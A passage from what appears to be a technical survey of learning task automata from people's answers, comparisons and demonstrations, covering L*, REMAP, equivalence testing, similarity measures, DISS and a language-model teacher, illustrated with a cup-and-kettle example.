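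Later work also allows for missing answers. According to a summary in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, by Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher*, by Mark Moeller and colleagues (2023), drops the assumptions that the learner can ask about any word and that someone can answer equivalence queries. Two of the newer variants of L* and L#, by Stan and colleagues and by Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, also allow words the person can't classify.

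It matters why the person doesn't know. If *kk* never happens, the helper can guess the answer without doing harm. But suppose the person can't decide whether *cck* counts because it depends on whether a guest is coming. Then the alphabet lacks a symbol for the guest, and either answer will be wrong on some days.

### Are comparisons easier than yes-or-no questions?

The learner can ask which of two words the person prefers, instead of asking whether a single word belongs to the language (a membership query). Shah and colleagues argue for mixing the two kinds of query because, they write, people are relatively bad at answering membership queries and less likely to make mistakes when comparing.

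Shah and colleagues' main source is *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), which they quote as finding that comparisons are more accurate but less informative than membership queries. The original sentence is about demonstrations, in which the person steers the robot through the task, not membership queries. The difference matters because steering a robot arm takes skill that answering yes or no doesn't require.

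Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that way of training (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. But they did not rate training with comparisons as significantly easier (p = 0.30). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each comparison, and one found it hard to tell what they were being asked. The study did not measure how often people chose the option they liked less.

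Two other works compare rankings with Likert scales, where people rate each item on a scale of several points, but these don't settle the question either. It seems plausible that a person would find it easier to say that *ck* is better than *kc* than to say whether *kc* counts, but the evidence Shah and colleagues cite, including these two works, doesn't show this for sequences of actions. Comparing is also harder in one way, because the person has to imagine two sequences instead of one.

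### Learning from comparisons and labels together

A comparison says nothing about membership unless the two are connected somehow. Shah and colleagues connect them with an assumption they call a membership-respecting preference. Write φ(x) = 1 if the word x fulfils the intent and φ(x) = 0 if it doesn't, and x ⪯ y if the person likes y at least as much as x. The assumption is then

x ⪯ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

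The person never prefers a failure to a success, but may prefer some successes to others and some failures to others.

The assumption is mild, but people can break it. If the intent accepts any cup followed by the kettle, it accepts a word in which the person takes out eight cups first. Someone might well prefer *k* alone because it leaves the counter clean. The learner would then conclude that if *k* fails, so does the word with eight cups, which contradicts the stated intent. The preference might reflect something useful about clutter, but the automaton can't represent it without changing which words it accepts.

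The formula also shows why comparisons carry less information. Before any question about x and y, there are four possibilities: both succeed, both fail, only x succeeds, or only y succeeds. A yes or no about x rules out two of them. If the person says that y is better, that rules out only one, the case where x succeeds and y fails. "Equally good" rules out two, and "I can't compare them" rules out none.

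Comparisons alone can't identify the intent, because any set of preferences fits both an automaton that accepts every word and one that accepts none. The learner therefore needs at least one label, meaning an answer to a membership query. If the person can rank all the words, a few labels are enough. With 11 words ranked from worst to best, a binary search finds where failures end and successes begin using at most four labels instead of 11.

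Shah and colleagues' learner works in rounds. It first uses a SAT solver to find up to two automata that fit all the answers so far. Then it picks up to four words that tell them apart, and from these chooses the best membership query and the best preference query, meaning the ones that leave the fewest candidates in the worst case. Finally, it decides which of the two to ask by weighing the cost of the question against how much it would narrow the search:

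loss = (cost of this question ÷ cost of the dearer kind) × (share of candidates left).

Suppose a label would leave half the candidates and a comparison would leave three quarters. If both take the same effort to answer, the label is better, with a loss of 0.5 against 0.75. If a label takes four times as much effort, its loss stays at 0.5 but the comparison's falls to 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, so the comparison is better. The learner combines a worst-case estimate of this loss with a record of how useful each kind of question has been. If the person keeps saying that they can't compare the words, the learner shifts towards labels.

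### What the comparisons cost

The main test was a robot task with coloured tiles. The robot must avoid lava and reach a charger, and if it gets wet, it must visit a dryer before charging. The learner already knew the rule about lava and the charger, and had to learn the one about the dryer. A program acted as the teacher, using a randomly generated ranking that was consistent with membership and left about a tenth of the pairs incomparable.

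As a baseline, Shah and colleagues ran a tree-based version of L* from the AALpy library. It needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries that the known rule couldn't answer, which happen to be the same numbers as in the cup-and-kettle run. The mixed learner also needed 2 equivalence queries and asked more questions in total, but it asked for fewer than 11 labels once a label counted as four times the effort of a comparison. As the effort assigned to a label rose, the learner used about two comparisons (2.03 on average) for each label it replaced. At this rate, replacing a label is worthwhile only if a comparison takes the person less than half as much effort.

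The exchange rate varies a lot between targets. Shah and colleagues also tested the learner on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small automata. These are four of the results when a label costs eight times as much as a comparison, averaged over 20 runs:

| Tomita language | Labels, no comparisons allowed | Labels, comparisons allowed | Comparisons | Comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
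| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

Language 4, which forbids more than two zeros in a row, resembles many household rules, such as "don't leave the kettle on for more than two steps". The learner needed 84 comparisons to save about ten labels. For a six-state version of the same rule, it needed 23.6 labels and 218.6 comparisons. Few people would answer that many questions, and these results came from a simulated teacher whose ranking was designed by hand to be informative.

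Mixing the two kinds of question also helps the learner catch mistakes. A no to *cck* contradicts nothing by itself. But if the person has said yes to *ck* and later says that *ck* and *cck* are equally good, no automaton fits all three answers. The SAT solver can identify which answers clash, and the learner can drop them or ask the person to reconsider. The solver also detects circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

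When answers conflict, the learner can't tell which one is wrong, so it may drop correct answers too. In a test on Tomita language 6, the number of questions rose with the error rate. With a person, it would be better to show the conflicting answers and ask which one they want to change.

### REMAP: comparisons instead of labels

REMAP, an algorithm by Hsiung and colleagues, replaces membership queries with questions that ask the person to compare two words. It keeps L*'s observation table but fills it with variables instead of yes-or-no answers. Each comparison becomes a constraint, such as "the variable for *ck* is greater than the variable for *c*". When the person says that two words are equally good, REMAP merges their variables. This step, called unification, keeps the number of different variables in the table no larger than the number of possible outputs, so the learner can look for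 matching rows as it does in L*.

For the cup and kettle, the outputs are 0 (not done) and 1 (done). The person first says that ε, *c* and *k* are equally good, so all three cells contain the same variable, u. The table is closed and consistent, and gives a one-state automaton with output u. The comparisons don't show whether u is 0 or 1, so a constraint solver picks a value. Suppose it picks 0. The automaton rejects everything, and the teacher returns the counterexample *ck* and its correct value, 1.

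The learner adds the prefixes *c* and *ck* as usual and asks for more comparisons. The person ranks *ck* above *c*, so *ck* gets a second variable, v, with u < v. The rows for ε and *c* are now equal, but adding *k* leads to u after one and to v after the other, so the learner adds the suffix *k*. The final table is the same as in the original run, with u in place of 0 and v in place of 1:

| Row | ε | *k* |
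|---|---|---|
| ε, *k* | u | u |
| *c*, *cc* | u | v |
| *ck*, *ckc*, *ckk* | v | v |

When the only outputs are 0 and 1, the solver can satisfy u < v only by setting u = 0 and v = 1, and the automaton is correct.

If the solver had picked 1 for u at the start, the first hypothesis would have accepted everything, and the learner would have needed another counterexample to correct it. This is why REMAP's limit on equivalence queries is slightly higher than L*'s. For an automaton with n states and |Σᴼ| outputs, REMAP needs at most n + |Σᴼ| − 1 equivalence queries, which is 4 in this example, compared with 3 for L*. Every counterexample either reveals the value of another variable or forces the learner to add a state. Both can happen only finitely many times, so the learner eventually stops with the smallest correct Moore machine. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to mn²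 ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 simulated tasks in which an agent had to, for example, deliver coffee and mail in an office, or gather materials and build tools in the right order. With exact equivalence queries, REMAP learned the correct machine every time. The number of comparisons followed the trend 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different words in the table. For 1,000 words, that is about 1,460 comparisons, which is more than the 1,000 labels L* would need. REMAP is therefore useful if people can compare words but can't label them reliably.

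The teacher in these tests was a program that never contradicted itself, and REMAP depends on this consistency more than Shah and colleagues' learner does. REMAP requires the teacher to compare any two words and to prefer one only if its output is higher, so the teacher must treat all successes as equally good. Suppose a person ranks *ck* above *cck*, because one cup is tidier than two, and ranks both above *c*. This ranking has three levels but there are only two outputs, so the solver finds no solution. Shah and colleagues' assumption allows for such a person. With REMAP, the designer would need to add an output for "done, but untidy", and the learner would then learn the preference for tidiness as part of the intent.

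*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) presents QUINTIC, a later algorithm from the same group that relates preferences to outputs differently. It assumes that the person compares the total value of everything that happens along the way, or a total in which later steps count for less. This suits someone who cares about how pleasant the whole morning was as well as whether the tea got made. But equal totals can arise in many ways, so the learner can no longer merge two variables when the person answers "equally good". It has to guess which variables are equal and backtrack when a guess fails, so a complete search takes a lot of computation. QUINTIC also still needs a teacher who compares consistently and can supply counterexamples.

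## Testing a hypothesis and finding counterexamples

Every version of L*, whether it uses labels or comparisons, eventually proposes an automaton and must then test whether that automaton is correct. This test, called an equivalence query, covers infinitely many words. A person who wants a cup and then the kettle can check *ck*, *cck* and *kcck*, but not every possible word. They also have no automaton of their own that a program could compare with the hypothesis.

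Testing can't prove a hypothesis correct, even when the target is a program that answers instantly, because any finite list of answers fits infinitely many automata. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) therefore describes the exact equivalence query as impossible for a black box, meaning a system that one can run but not look inside.

The person could try to read the automaton instead, but people are poor at checking formal models. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues where participants were right 45% of the time, the rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees, and the format made no significant difference. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right, so asking "are you sure?" would hardly help a learner. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand temporal logic, points out that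 nothing catches such a mistake later, because a tool applies whatever rule it receives.

In practice, learners replace the equivalence query with something weaker.

### Random tests

Angluin suggested replacing the equivalence query with a batch of membership queries. The learner draws words at random from a fixed source and asks the person about each one. If an answer contradicts the hypothesis, that word is the counterexample, and the learner repairs its table as usual. If none does, the learner stops. The i-th check needs

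(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests, rounded up. Here ε is the share of words that the designer is willing to let the automaton get wrong, and δ is the acceptable risk of ending up with an automaton worse than that.

To derive the formula, suppose the hypothesis is wrong on at least a share ε of the words. One random word misses the error with probability at most 1 − ε, so q words all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is less than e^(−εq). With the formula's value of q, this is at most δ/2ⁱ on the i-th check. Any check could end the learning too early, but the total probability of this is at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

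With ε = δ = 0.05, the first check needs 74 tests and the second needs 88. In the cup-and-kettle run, the second hypothesis is correct, so the person would have to answer all 88 questions to confirm an automaton that took 11 questions to build. Lowering δ adds fewer tests than lowering ε. Reducing δ to 0.01 raises the first check from 74 tests to 106, while reducing ε to 0.01 instead raises it to 369.

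A person can't answer 369 questions in moments, as a program can, and also makes mistakes. If 5% of the answers are wrong at random, the chance that all 88 are right is about 1%. Even if the hypothesis is correct, a wrong answer would then almost certainly produce a false counterexample, so there is little point in choosing an ε below the person's error rate.

The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that the test words come from. Consider the automaton that came from one wrong answer, in which a second cup cancels the first. How often this false rule gives a wrong verdict depends on where the words come from:

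| Source of the test words | Words the false rule gets wrong | Chance that 88 tests all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| random words of 4 symbols | 18.8% | practically zero |
| random words of 20 symbols | 1.7% | 22% |
| mornings on which the person takes out one cup | 0% | 100% |

Longer random words are worse tests here because almost all of them contain a cup and kettle in a pattern that both automata accept. In the last row, no number of tests can expose the false rule. The guarantee still holds because the error rate of 0% is below 5%. But if a guest stays for a week and the person takes out two cups every morning before putting the kettle on, the automaton will be wrong every time.

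Hsiung and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same kind for REMAP, their learner that asks for comparisons, and it has the same limitation.

### Systematic tests

Software testers often use the structure of the hypothesis to choose test words, which is called conformance testing. The classic technique is the W-method, which *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) credits to Chow and Vasilevskii. Each test word consists of a prefix that leads to a known state of the hypothesis, any sequence of up to k + 1 symbols, and a suffix that tells states apart.

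For the cup and kettle, the words ε, *c* and *ck* lead to the three states, and the suffixes ε and *k* separate them. The number k is how many more states the true automaton may have than the hypothesis:

| Extra states allowed (k) | Different test words | Not already in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 2 | 47 | 36 |

The first row contains exactly the 11 words that the learner asked about while building the automaton, so the finished table already rules out every other automaton with at most three states. Ruling out a four-state intent takes 12 more questions. If the person answers every question correctly, the hypothesis agrees with all the answers, and the intent has at most four states, then the hypothesis is right on every word.

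The same 12 questions would also expose the false rule, because one of them is about *cckk*, which the automaton rejects although it contains a cup and then the kettle, whereas 88 random questions might miss the error. But testing can't determine how many states the person's intent has, so the designer has to assume a value for k.

The number of tests grows with |Σ|ᵏ, where |Σ| is the size of the alphabet. Kruger and colleagues illustrate this with a vending machine that has four inputs: a one-euro coin and buttons for coffee, espresso and tea. Coffee costs one euro, espresso costs two, and the machine never dispenses tea. The learner's hypothesis wrongly predicts that two euros buy only one coffee. With k = 2, the W-method generates 112 tests for this hypothesis. The espresso and tea buttons never change the hypothesis's state, and leaving them out of the middle part of each test reduces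 the number to 12. These 12 tests still include the counterexample, which is two coins followed by two requests for coffee.

A household alphabet may also contain symbols that seem to change nothing, such as opening a curtain. Leaving them out of the middle part of the tests reduces the number of questions, but the learner may miss a counterexample if one of them matters. Kruger and colleagues therefore mix several restricted sets of tests and favour those that have found counterexamples before.

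Knowing which sequences are impossible reduces the number of tests as well as the number of membership queries. In a toy model of an internet security protocol, *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* reduces the number of tests from seven to one by using a complete description of the sequences that lead to errors.

Even with such savings, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) calls the search for counterexamples the main bottleneck in applications of automata learning. It cites experiments in which W-method tests found significantly more faults than ordinary random testing, including faults the method does not guarantee to find. A small systematic set of tests therefore seems better than random words for a person with limited patience, though these experiments tested machines rather than people.

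### Stopping after a fixed number of questions

Many learners stop at a limit, as the helper in the maze game did. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allowed their language model between 0 and 32 questions per round. Ye and colleagues limited the number of rounds because a teacher's errors can produce a language that no finite automaton matches, in which case the learner might never stop.

A limit guarantees only that the learning ends. If the tests were random and all m passed, the designer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/m) for words from the same source. This bound is 22% for 12 tests and 3.3% for 88.

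A learner with few questions left can ask about words on which the remaining candidate automata disagree. Shah and colleagues' learner does this, and Roy and Huang also choose their questions this way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the method candidate elimination. In their experiments with a language model as the teacher, it did as well as L* or better. They suggest that L* asks many questions that matter little, each of which gives the model another chance to hallucinate an answer.

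Candidate elimination searches for the smallest automaton that fits the answers, which may be the wrong one. If the person has wrongly said no to *cck*, the only three-state automaton that fits the 11 answers is the one with the false rule. A learner that considered only automata of the smallest size would have no other candidate to compare it with, so it would stop there.

### Letting a helper act on the hypothesis

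A helper can also test an automaton by acting on it and seeing what goes wrong. Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) tried this early on in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a simulated aircraft flying over a grid. A three-by-three patch of the grid with more than six buildings is a region of type R₀, and patches with more than six trees, barrels or stones are types R₁, R₂ and R₃ respectively. These four types are the automaton's alphabet, and a task is a rule about which regions the aircraft visits and in what order.

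To answer a membership query, a demonstrator flies the proposed sequence. The environment signals whether this completed the task, so nobody has to imagine a scene or judge it. If nobody can fly the sequence, the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the demonstrator records several flights that follow the sequence.

L* then proposes an automaton, and the program trains a helper to act on it. The program learns a reward function from the recorded flights. This function is a neural network whose inputs include the aircraft's surroundings and the current state of the automaton. The program then runs the trained helper repeatedly in simulation and measures how often it completes the task. If the success rate reaches a chosen threshold, the program keeps the automaton. Otherwise, it runs simulations to find a sequence on which the automaton and the environment disagree, and gives that sequence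 to L* as a counterexample.

In experiments with three tasks, the program found the correct automaton each time, in at most three rounds. Memarian and colleagues compared the trained helper with two others that used the same general kind of learning. One had no memory at all. The other had four bits of memory, each recording whether the aircraft had already visited one type of region. These are the average success rates in ten new, randomly generated environments:

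| Task | With learned automaton | With four memory bits | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| 2 | above 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

Task 3 requires visits to R₀, R₁, R₂, R₃ and then R₀ again, and any other order fails the task permanently. Memarian and colleagues attribute the low score of the helper with four bits to the repeated region. After the first four visits, every bit is 1, and the second visit to R₀ changes nothing, so the memory is the same with one visit left as it is when the task is finished. On the first task, this helper did almost as well as the learned automaton.

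### An automaton that accepted too much

One of the wrong hypotheses for task 3 accepted the correct sequence, R₀R₁R₂R₃R₀, so testing it on a successful flight would not have revealed the error. But it also accepted R₀R₂R₀R₁R₂R₃R₀, in which the aircraft wrongly visits R₂, returns to R₀ and then completes the route. Under this hypothesis, the aircraft could undo the wrong visit by starting again, whereas in the real task, a wrong visit makes the flight fail regardless of what follows.

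Membership queries make this kind of error easy to miss. The task can still be completed after R₀R₁ but not after R₀R₂, yet the answer to "does this complete the task?" is no in both cases. The learner can find the difference only by trying a continuation that completes the task after R₀R₁.

In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) use a question that also covers whether any continuation could still make the word acceptable. For R₀R₁ the answer would be "not yet", and for R₀R₂ "never". They prove that their version of L* always needs fewer questions than the original when there are words that no continuation can make acceptable, as in task 3. It wouldn't help with the cup and kettle, because the person can always take out a cup and put the kettle on later.

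The method was developed for programs that read text and report where an error occurs, but "can this still be saved?" also seems a natural question for a person watching a helper at work.

The threshold in the aircraft experiment doesn't guarantee that the final automaton is correct. A helper that always flew directly from one required region to the next would succeed every time, even with the hypothesis that accepted too much. The error matters only if the helper acts on it, for example by taking a shortcut over R₂ on the way to R₁. Memarian and colleagues could check that the final automata were correct because they had defined the tasks themselves.

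The paper's simulator also contained the correct verdict for every sequence. A simulated kitchen can show whether the kettle ends up on, but not whether the person wanted two cups. To learn that, the helper would have to act in front of the person and wait for an objection. The paper doesn't report how many membership queries or simulated flights the learning took, so it gives no estimate of how often a person would have to watch.

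### What successes and failures can refute

A new demonstration is an easy way to test the automaton, since the person only has to do the task once more. If the automaton rejects what they did, it is too strict, and the demonstration is a counterexample. For example, someone who takes out two cups and then puts the kettle on refutes the false rule without having to answer any questions.

If an automaton accepts every sequence the person would accept, plus some wrong ones, successful demonstrations cannot refute it. In task 3, only one sequence succeeds and the wrong hypothesis accepted it, so more successful flights could not have refuted that hypothesis.

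A helper's own failures provide the missing evidence. If the helper carries out a sequence that the automaton accepts and the person says it is wrong, the automaton is too permissive:

| Evidence | Can refute an automaton that is too strict? | Can refute one that is too permissive? |
|---|---|---|
| the person succeeds | yes | no |
| the helper follows the automaton and succeeds | no | no |
| the helper follows the automaton and fails | no | yes |
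| the person labels a test word | yes | yes |

The second row shows why a long run of successes proves little about the automaton. The helper only does things that the automaton accepts, so it never discovers what else the person would have liked. Similarly, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma that defected forever never found out that its partner would forgive.

Demonstrations are most valuable when very few sequences succeed. Suppose the learner starts task 3 with the hypothesis that nothing completes the task, and tests it on random words of five symbols. Of the 4⁵ = 1,024 such words, only one completes the task. The learner needs 710 tests for an even chance of finding it. With the 74 tests in Angluin's formula, the chance is only about 7%, so in 93% of cases the learner would stop with an automaton that rejects everything. This automaton would satisfy the formula's guarantee, because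 it is wrong on only 0.1% of the possible words. It would be useless to a helper, but one successful demonstration would be enough to refute it.

Both kinds of evidence can mislead. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that the correct automaton may reject a demonstration because the demonstrator slipped or the recording stopped before the end. A learner that treated such a recording as a success would change a correct automaton to accept a sequence it should reject. A helper may also fail for reasons unrelated to the automaton, such as by dropping the cup. Memarian and colleagues avoid this problem by running the automaton on the sequence that the aircraft actually flew and comparing the result with the environment's. If both reject the sequence, it isn't a counterexample. A household helper could do the same if its alphabet has a symbol for dropping a cup.

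Failures in a real home also have consequences that simulated ones don't. It would make sense to try questionable sequences in a description or animation first, and to let the helper carry them out only when a mistake is easy to undo.

### Measuring how close two automata are

Researchers who know the correct automaton can measure how close a learned one is to it. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity from the maze game, which is the number of words both automata accept divided by the number that at least one accepts. Most intents accept infinitely many words, so researchers have to count only words up to some maximum length, and the length they choose affects the result.

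For the cup and kettle, the automaton with the false rule accepts only correct words, but not all of them. An automaton that accepts everything makes a useful comparison:

| Words counted | False rule | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3 symbols | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| up to 4 symbols | 12/16 = 0.75 | 16/31 = 0.52 |
| up to 10 symbols | 1,672/1,981 = 0.84 | 1,981/2,047 = 0.97 |

The score of the false rule falls and then rises, although the automaton stays the same. At ten symbols, the automaton that accepts everything comes out ahead, because almost every long random word contains a cup followed by the kettle. A helper with this automaton would treat the task as finished before anyone had done anything. A score of 0.84 or 0.97 therefore means little unless one knows which words were tested.

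Counting longer words doesn't solve the problem. Parker, Yancey and Yancey (2016), in *Regular Language Distance and Entropy*, show that the score may never settle on one value. If one automaton accepts every word over two symbols and another accepts only those of even length, the similarity keeps switching between about 1/3 and 2/3 as the maximum length increases. They prove that averaging the scores over all lengths always gives a definite value. For the false rule, however, that value is 1, the same as for a perfect match, because the share of words it gets wrong approaches zero as the maximum length increases.

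*Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (Fisman and Meirom, 2026) reviews several alternatives, including one that gives less weight to longer words. If each additional symbol halves a word's weight, the false rule scores about 0.97, mainly because neither automaton accepts any word with fewer than two symbols.

Fisman and Meirom's own measure is based on the number of changes needed to turn a word from one language into a word from the other, as a share of the word's length. If the number of changes is fixed, this share approaches zero as words get longer. Ignoring a fixed number of changes is reasonable for some comparisons of very long sequences, but it doesn't suit a helper. Inserting a cup and the kettle at the start turns any record into a successful one, so the measure gives a distance of zero between the intent and an automaton that accepts everything. Fisman and Meirom acknowledge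 that such differences matter in some applications, and suggest combining their measure with a more sensitive one.

For an intent automaton, reporting wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately, on words that are likely to occur, is more informative. Among the 31 words of up to four symbols, 16 fulfil the cup-and-kettle intent and 15 don't. The false rule wrongly rejects 4 of the 16 and accepts none of the 15. The automaton that accepts everything rejects none of the 16 but wrongly accepts all 15. A helper using the false rule may fetch a cup that nobody needs, while one using the automaton that accepts everything will never put the kettle on.

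## Working from recorded demonstrations when nobody answers questions

Sometimes the learner has nobody to ask. The person may have moved out, or a camera may have recorded the kitchen long before anyone thought of building a helper. The learner then has only a fixed set of demonstrations, usually successful ones, and needs other evidence of what would have failed.

### Why recordings leave the intent open

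E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, even if it eventually sees every word in the language. Suppose one person accepts any number of cups followed by the kettle (*ck*, *cck*, *ccck* and so on), while others set a limit of one cup, two cups or some larger number. If the learner sees up to five cups and concludes that there is no limit, it will be wrong about the person whose limit is five, and no later demonstration from that person will reveal the mistake. If it always waits for more evidence before drawing that conclusion, it will never learn that the first person has no limit.

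Labels for failures remove this obstacle, but only in the long run. A learner that eventually receives a "yes" or "no" label for every possible word can keep proposing the first automaton on a fixed list that fits the labels so far. After finitely many changes it settles on a correct one, though it can't detect when this has happened. At any moment it has only finitely many labels, and *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that these generally don't identify the language. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) counts the automata that fit a small set of labels over three symbols. If *y*, *xyy* and *yyy* succeed and *xxz*, *xyz* and *yzz* fail, 12 automata with two states and 2,243 with three states fit.

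A passive learner therefore has to prefer some automata to others. The usual choice is the smallest, but Gold showed in 1978 that finding it is NP-hard.

### Merging states and searching for the smallest automaton

The two common methods start from a prefix tree, in which recordings with the same beginning share a branch. Suppose the learner has four labelled recordings for the cup and kettle, where *ck* and *kck* succeed and *k* and *kc* fail. The tree has six nodes, one for each recording and one each for the prefixes ε and *c*.

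State merging treats nodes as the same state unless the labels forbid it:

1. Merging *c* with ε would force *k* and *ck* together, because adding a *k* leads to both. One fails and the other succeeds, so *c* has to be a separate state.
2. Merging *k* with ε works. It forces *kc* to join *c* and *kck* to join *ck*, and no labels clash.
3. The success *ck* can't join either of the other two states, because both now contain a failure. It becomes the third state.

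The result has the right number of states, but three transitions are missing. No record shows a second cup in a row, or anything that happens after the task is done. There are 3³ = 27 ways to fill the gaps. Each gives a different language, and only one is the person's intent.

Merging is fast but greedy. The learner doesn't undo early merges, so the result may not be the smallest automaton. A variant called evidence-driven state merging reduces this risk by starting with the merges that bring the most matching labels together.

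The alternative is an exact search with a SAT solver. In the version Vazquez-Chanlatte describes, the program uses the solver to check whether any automaton with one state fits the labels, then any with two, and so on until it finds one that fits. It then minimizes the number of transitions between different states. To list further solutions, it excludes each one it has found and runs the solver again.

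For the four records above, this search finds an automaton with only two states. The start state accepts. Either symbol leads from there to a rejecting state, where another cup changes nothing and the kettle leads back to the start. This automaton fits all four records, but it also accepts two other sequences: doing nothing, and putting the kettle on twice. Adding a label that marks doing nothing as a failure would rule it out. The preference for small automata is an assumption about what people want, and here it leads to the wrong automaton.

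### Learning from the routes a person avoided

A demonstration contains more information than a word on a list of successes, because the person could have acted differently. If someone walks around the table when a clear path leads straight to the kettle, they probably have a reason. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm based on this idea, called DISS.

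Their example is the task with lava, water and a charger that Shah and colleagues later used to test comparisons. An agent moves on an 8 × 8 grid, and at each step there is a 1 in 32 chance that wind pushes it down. Suppose the learner already knows that the agent should avoid lava and reach a charger. In the demonstration, the agent slips into water. It could then go straight to the charger, but it goes to a drying tile first, a detour that the known rules don't explain.

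DISS measures how badly a candidate task explains a demonstration by computing the demonstration's surprise, −ln Pr(demonstration | task). A planner calculates this probability by assuming that a person with the task tends to succeed but otherwise moves as unpredictably as possible. Under this assumption, any one successful path in a grid without wind is e^λ times as likely as any one failed path. The experiments used λ = 10, which gives a factor of about 22,000.

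Suppose that after the slip there are 20 direct routes to the charger and one route through the drying tile. If all 21 count as successes, the probability of the detour is 1/21 and its surprise is ln 21, or about 3.0. If the direct routes count as failures, the probability of the detour rises to 0.999 and its surprise falls to about 0.001. A single label can make this change because DISS drops blank tiles and merges repeats, so all 20 direct routes become the same word, "water, charger".

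The learner doesn't know in advance which label to change, so DISS works in rounds:

1. A SAT solver lists the 20 smallest automata that fit the labels guessed so far. DISS picks one at random, with smaller ones more likely.
2. The planner predicts behaviour under this candidate, and DISS calculates where leaving the demonstrated path would affect the surprise most.
3. DISS picks a path that leaves the demonstration at such a point. If the demonstration would be less surprising with that alternative less attractive, DISS picks a path that the candidate accepts and labels it a failure. In the opposite case, it picks a path that the candidate rejects and labels it a success.
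4. DISS adds the new label and starts the next round. Every ten rounds it returns to one of the best sets of labels so far, so a bad guess need not be permanent.

DISS ranks the candidates by their energy, size + θ · surprise, where size is the number of bits needed to write the automaton down. A new rule lowers the energy only if it reduces θ · surprise by more than it increases the size. In Vazquez-Chanlatte's encoding, each transition of a four-state automaton over four colours takes 6 bits. With θ = 1, as in the experiments, the saving of 3.0 in the example above is too small to justify even one transition. The actual grid offers far more alternative routes, and there the drying rule did save more than it added.

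Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, DISS started with the rules about lava and the charger and a single unfinished demonstration, and found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, it started with no rules and two complete demonstrations, and after about 15 rounds it learned that touching lava makes the task impossible to complete. The best automaton in each experiment included the rule about drying off. DISS found better candidates sooner than either a search through automata in order of size or a version of DISS that chose at random where to leave the path. DISS took 353 seconds in the first experiment and 542 in the second.

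Unlike the passive learners above, DISS doesn't need to know whether a demonstration succeeded, so it can learn from one in which the agent slipped or hadn't finished. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that this doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the aim is a probability distribution over languages, which will hopefully concentrate on the right one, rather than exact identification.

DISS needs a model of what the person could have done. It also assumes that the person's choices were related to the task, so someone who walks around the table to look out of the window could give the learner a false rule. If two actions lead to exactly the same place, the algorithm may treat the one the person didn't take as one they avoided, and may even label a successful demonstration as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives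 them different values.

DISS also can't learn about things that aren't in the environment. For example, if the grid has no lava, no demonstration can show that the agent avoids it. In the experiments, the learned automata differed from the correct one mainly in what they accepted after the agent had reached the charger, because little could happen after that within the planner's limit of 15 steps.

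### Adding a language model that may say "unsure"

A user who recorded demonstrations may also have described the task in words. In *L\*LM*, a language model answers membership queries from such a description, and DISS uses the demonstrations to supply labels that the description doesn't determine. Each round begins with the labels DISS has guessed. The learner then sends the language model a limited number of queries, fits an automaton, and passes it to DISS, which guesses the next label.

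The model writes out its reasoning first, and a formal grammar then restricts its final answer to "yes", "no" or, in some runs, "unsure". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added the third option because the model often wrote that it was unsure and then made up an answer anyway. They used the grid with the water and the charger again, with two demonstrations and the model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, and varied four things:

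- whether the description included the drying rule or had "unknown" in its place
- whether the model could say "unsure"
- whether the learner was L* or a SAT-based learner using candidate elimination
- how many questions the learner could ask per round, from 0 to 32

With no questions, the runs never found an automaton with energy as low as the correct one's. More questions generally led to lower energy. Many runs found the correct automaton, and others found one that was almost impossible to tell apart from it using those demonstrations on that grid. The demonstrations were still needed even when the description was complete, since the learner took 5 to 15 rounds of DISS to find a good automaton.

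The SAT-based learner ignores an "unsure" and asks another question. L* needs a value in every cell of its table, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recorded "unsure" as "no". Even with this crude substitution, allowing "unsure" helped L* more than it helped the SAT-based learner. L* did worst when the drying rule was missing and the model had to answer yes or no. Overall, the SAT-based learner did as well as L* or better, and L* often ended with slightly more energy than the correct automaton.

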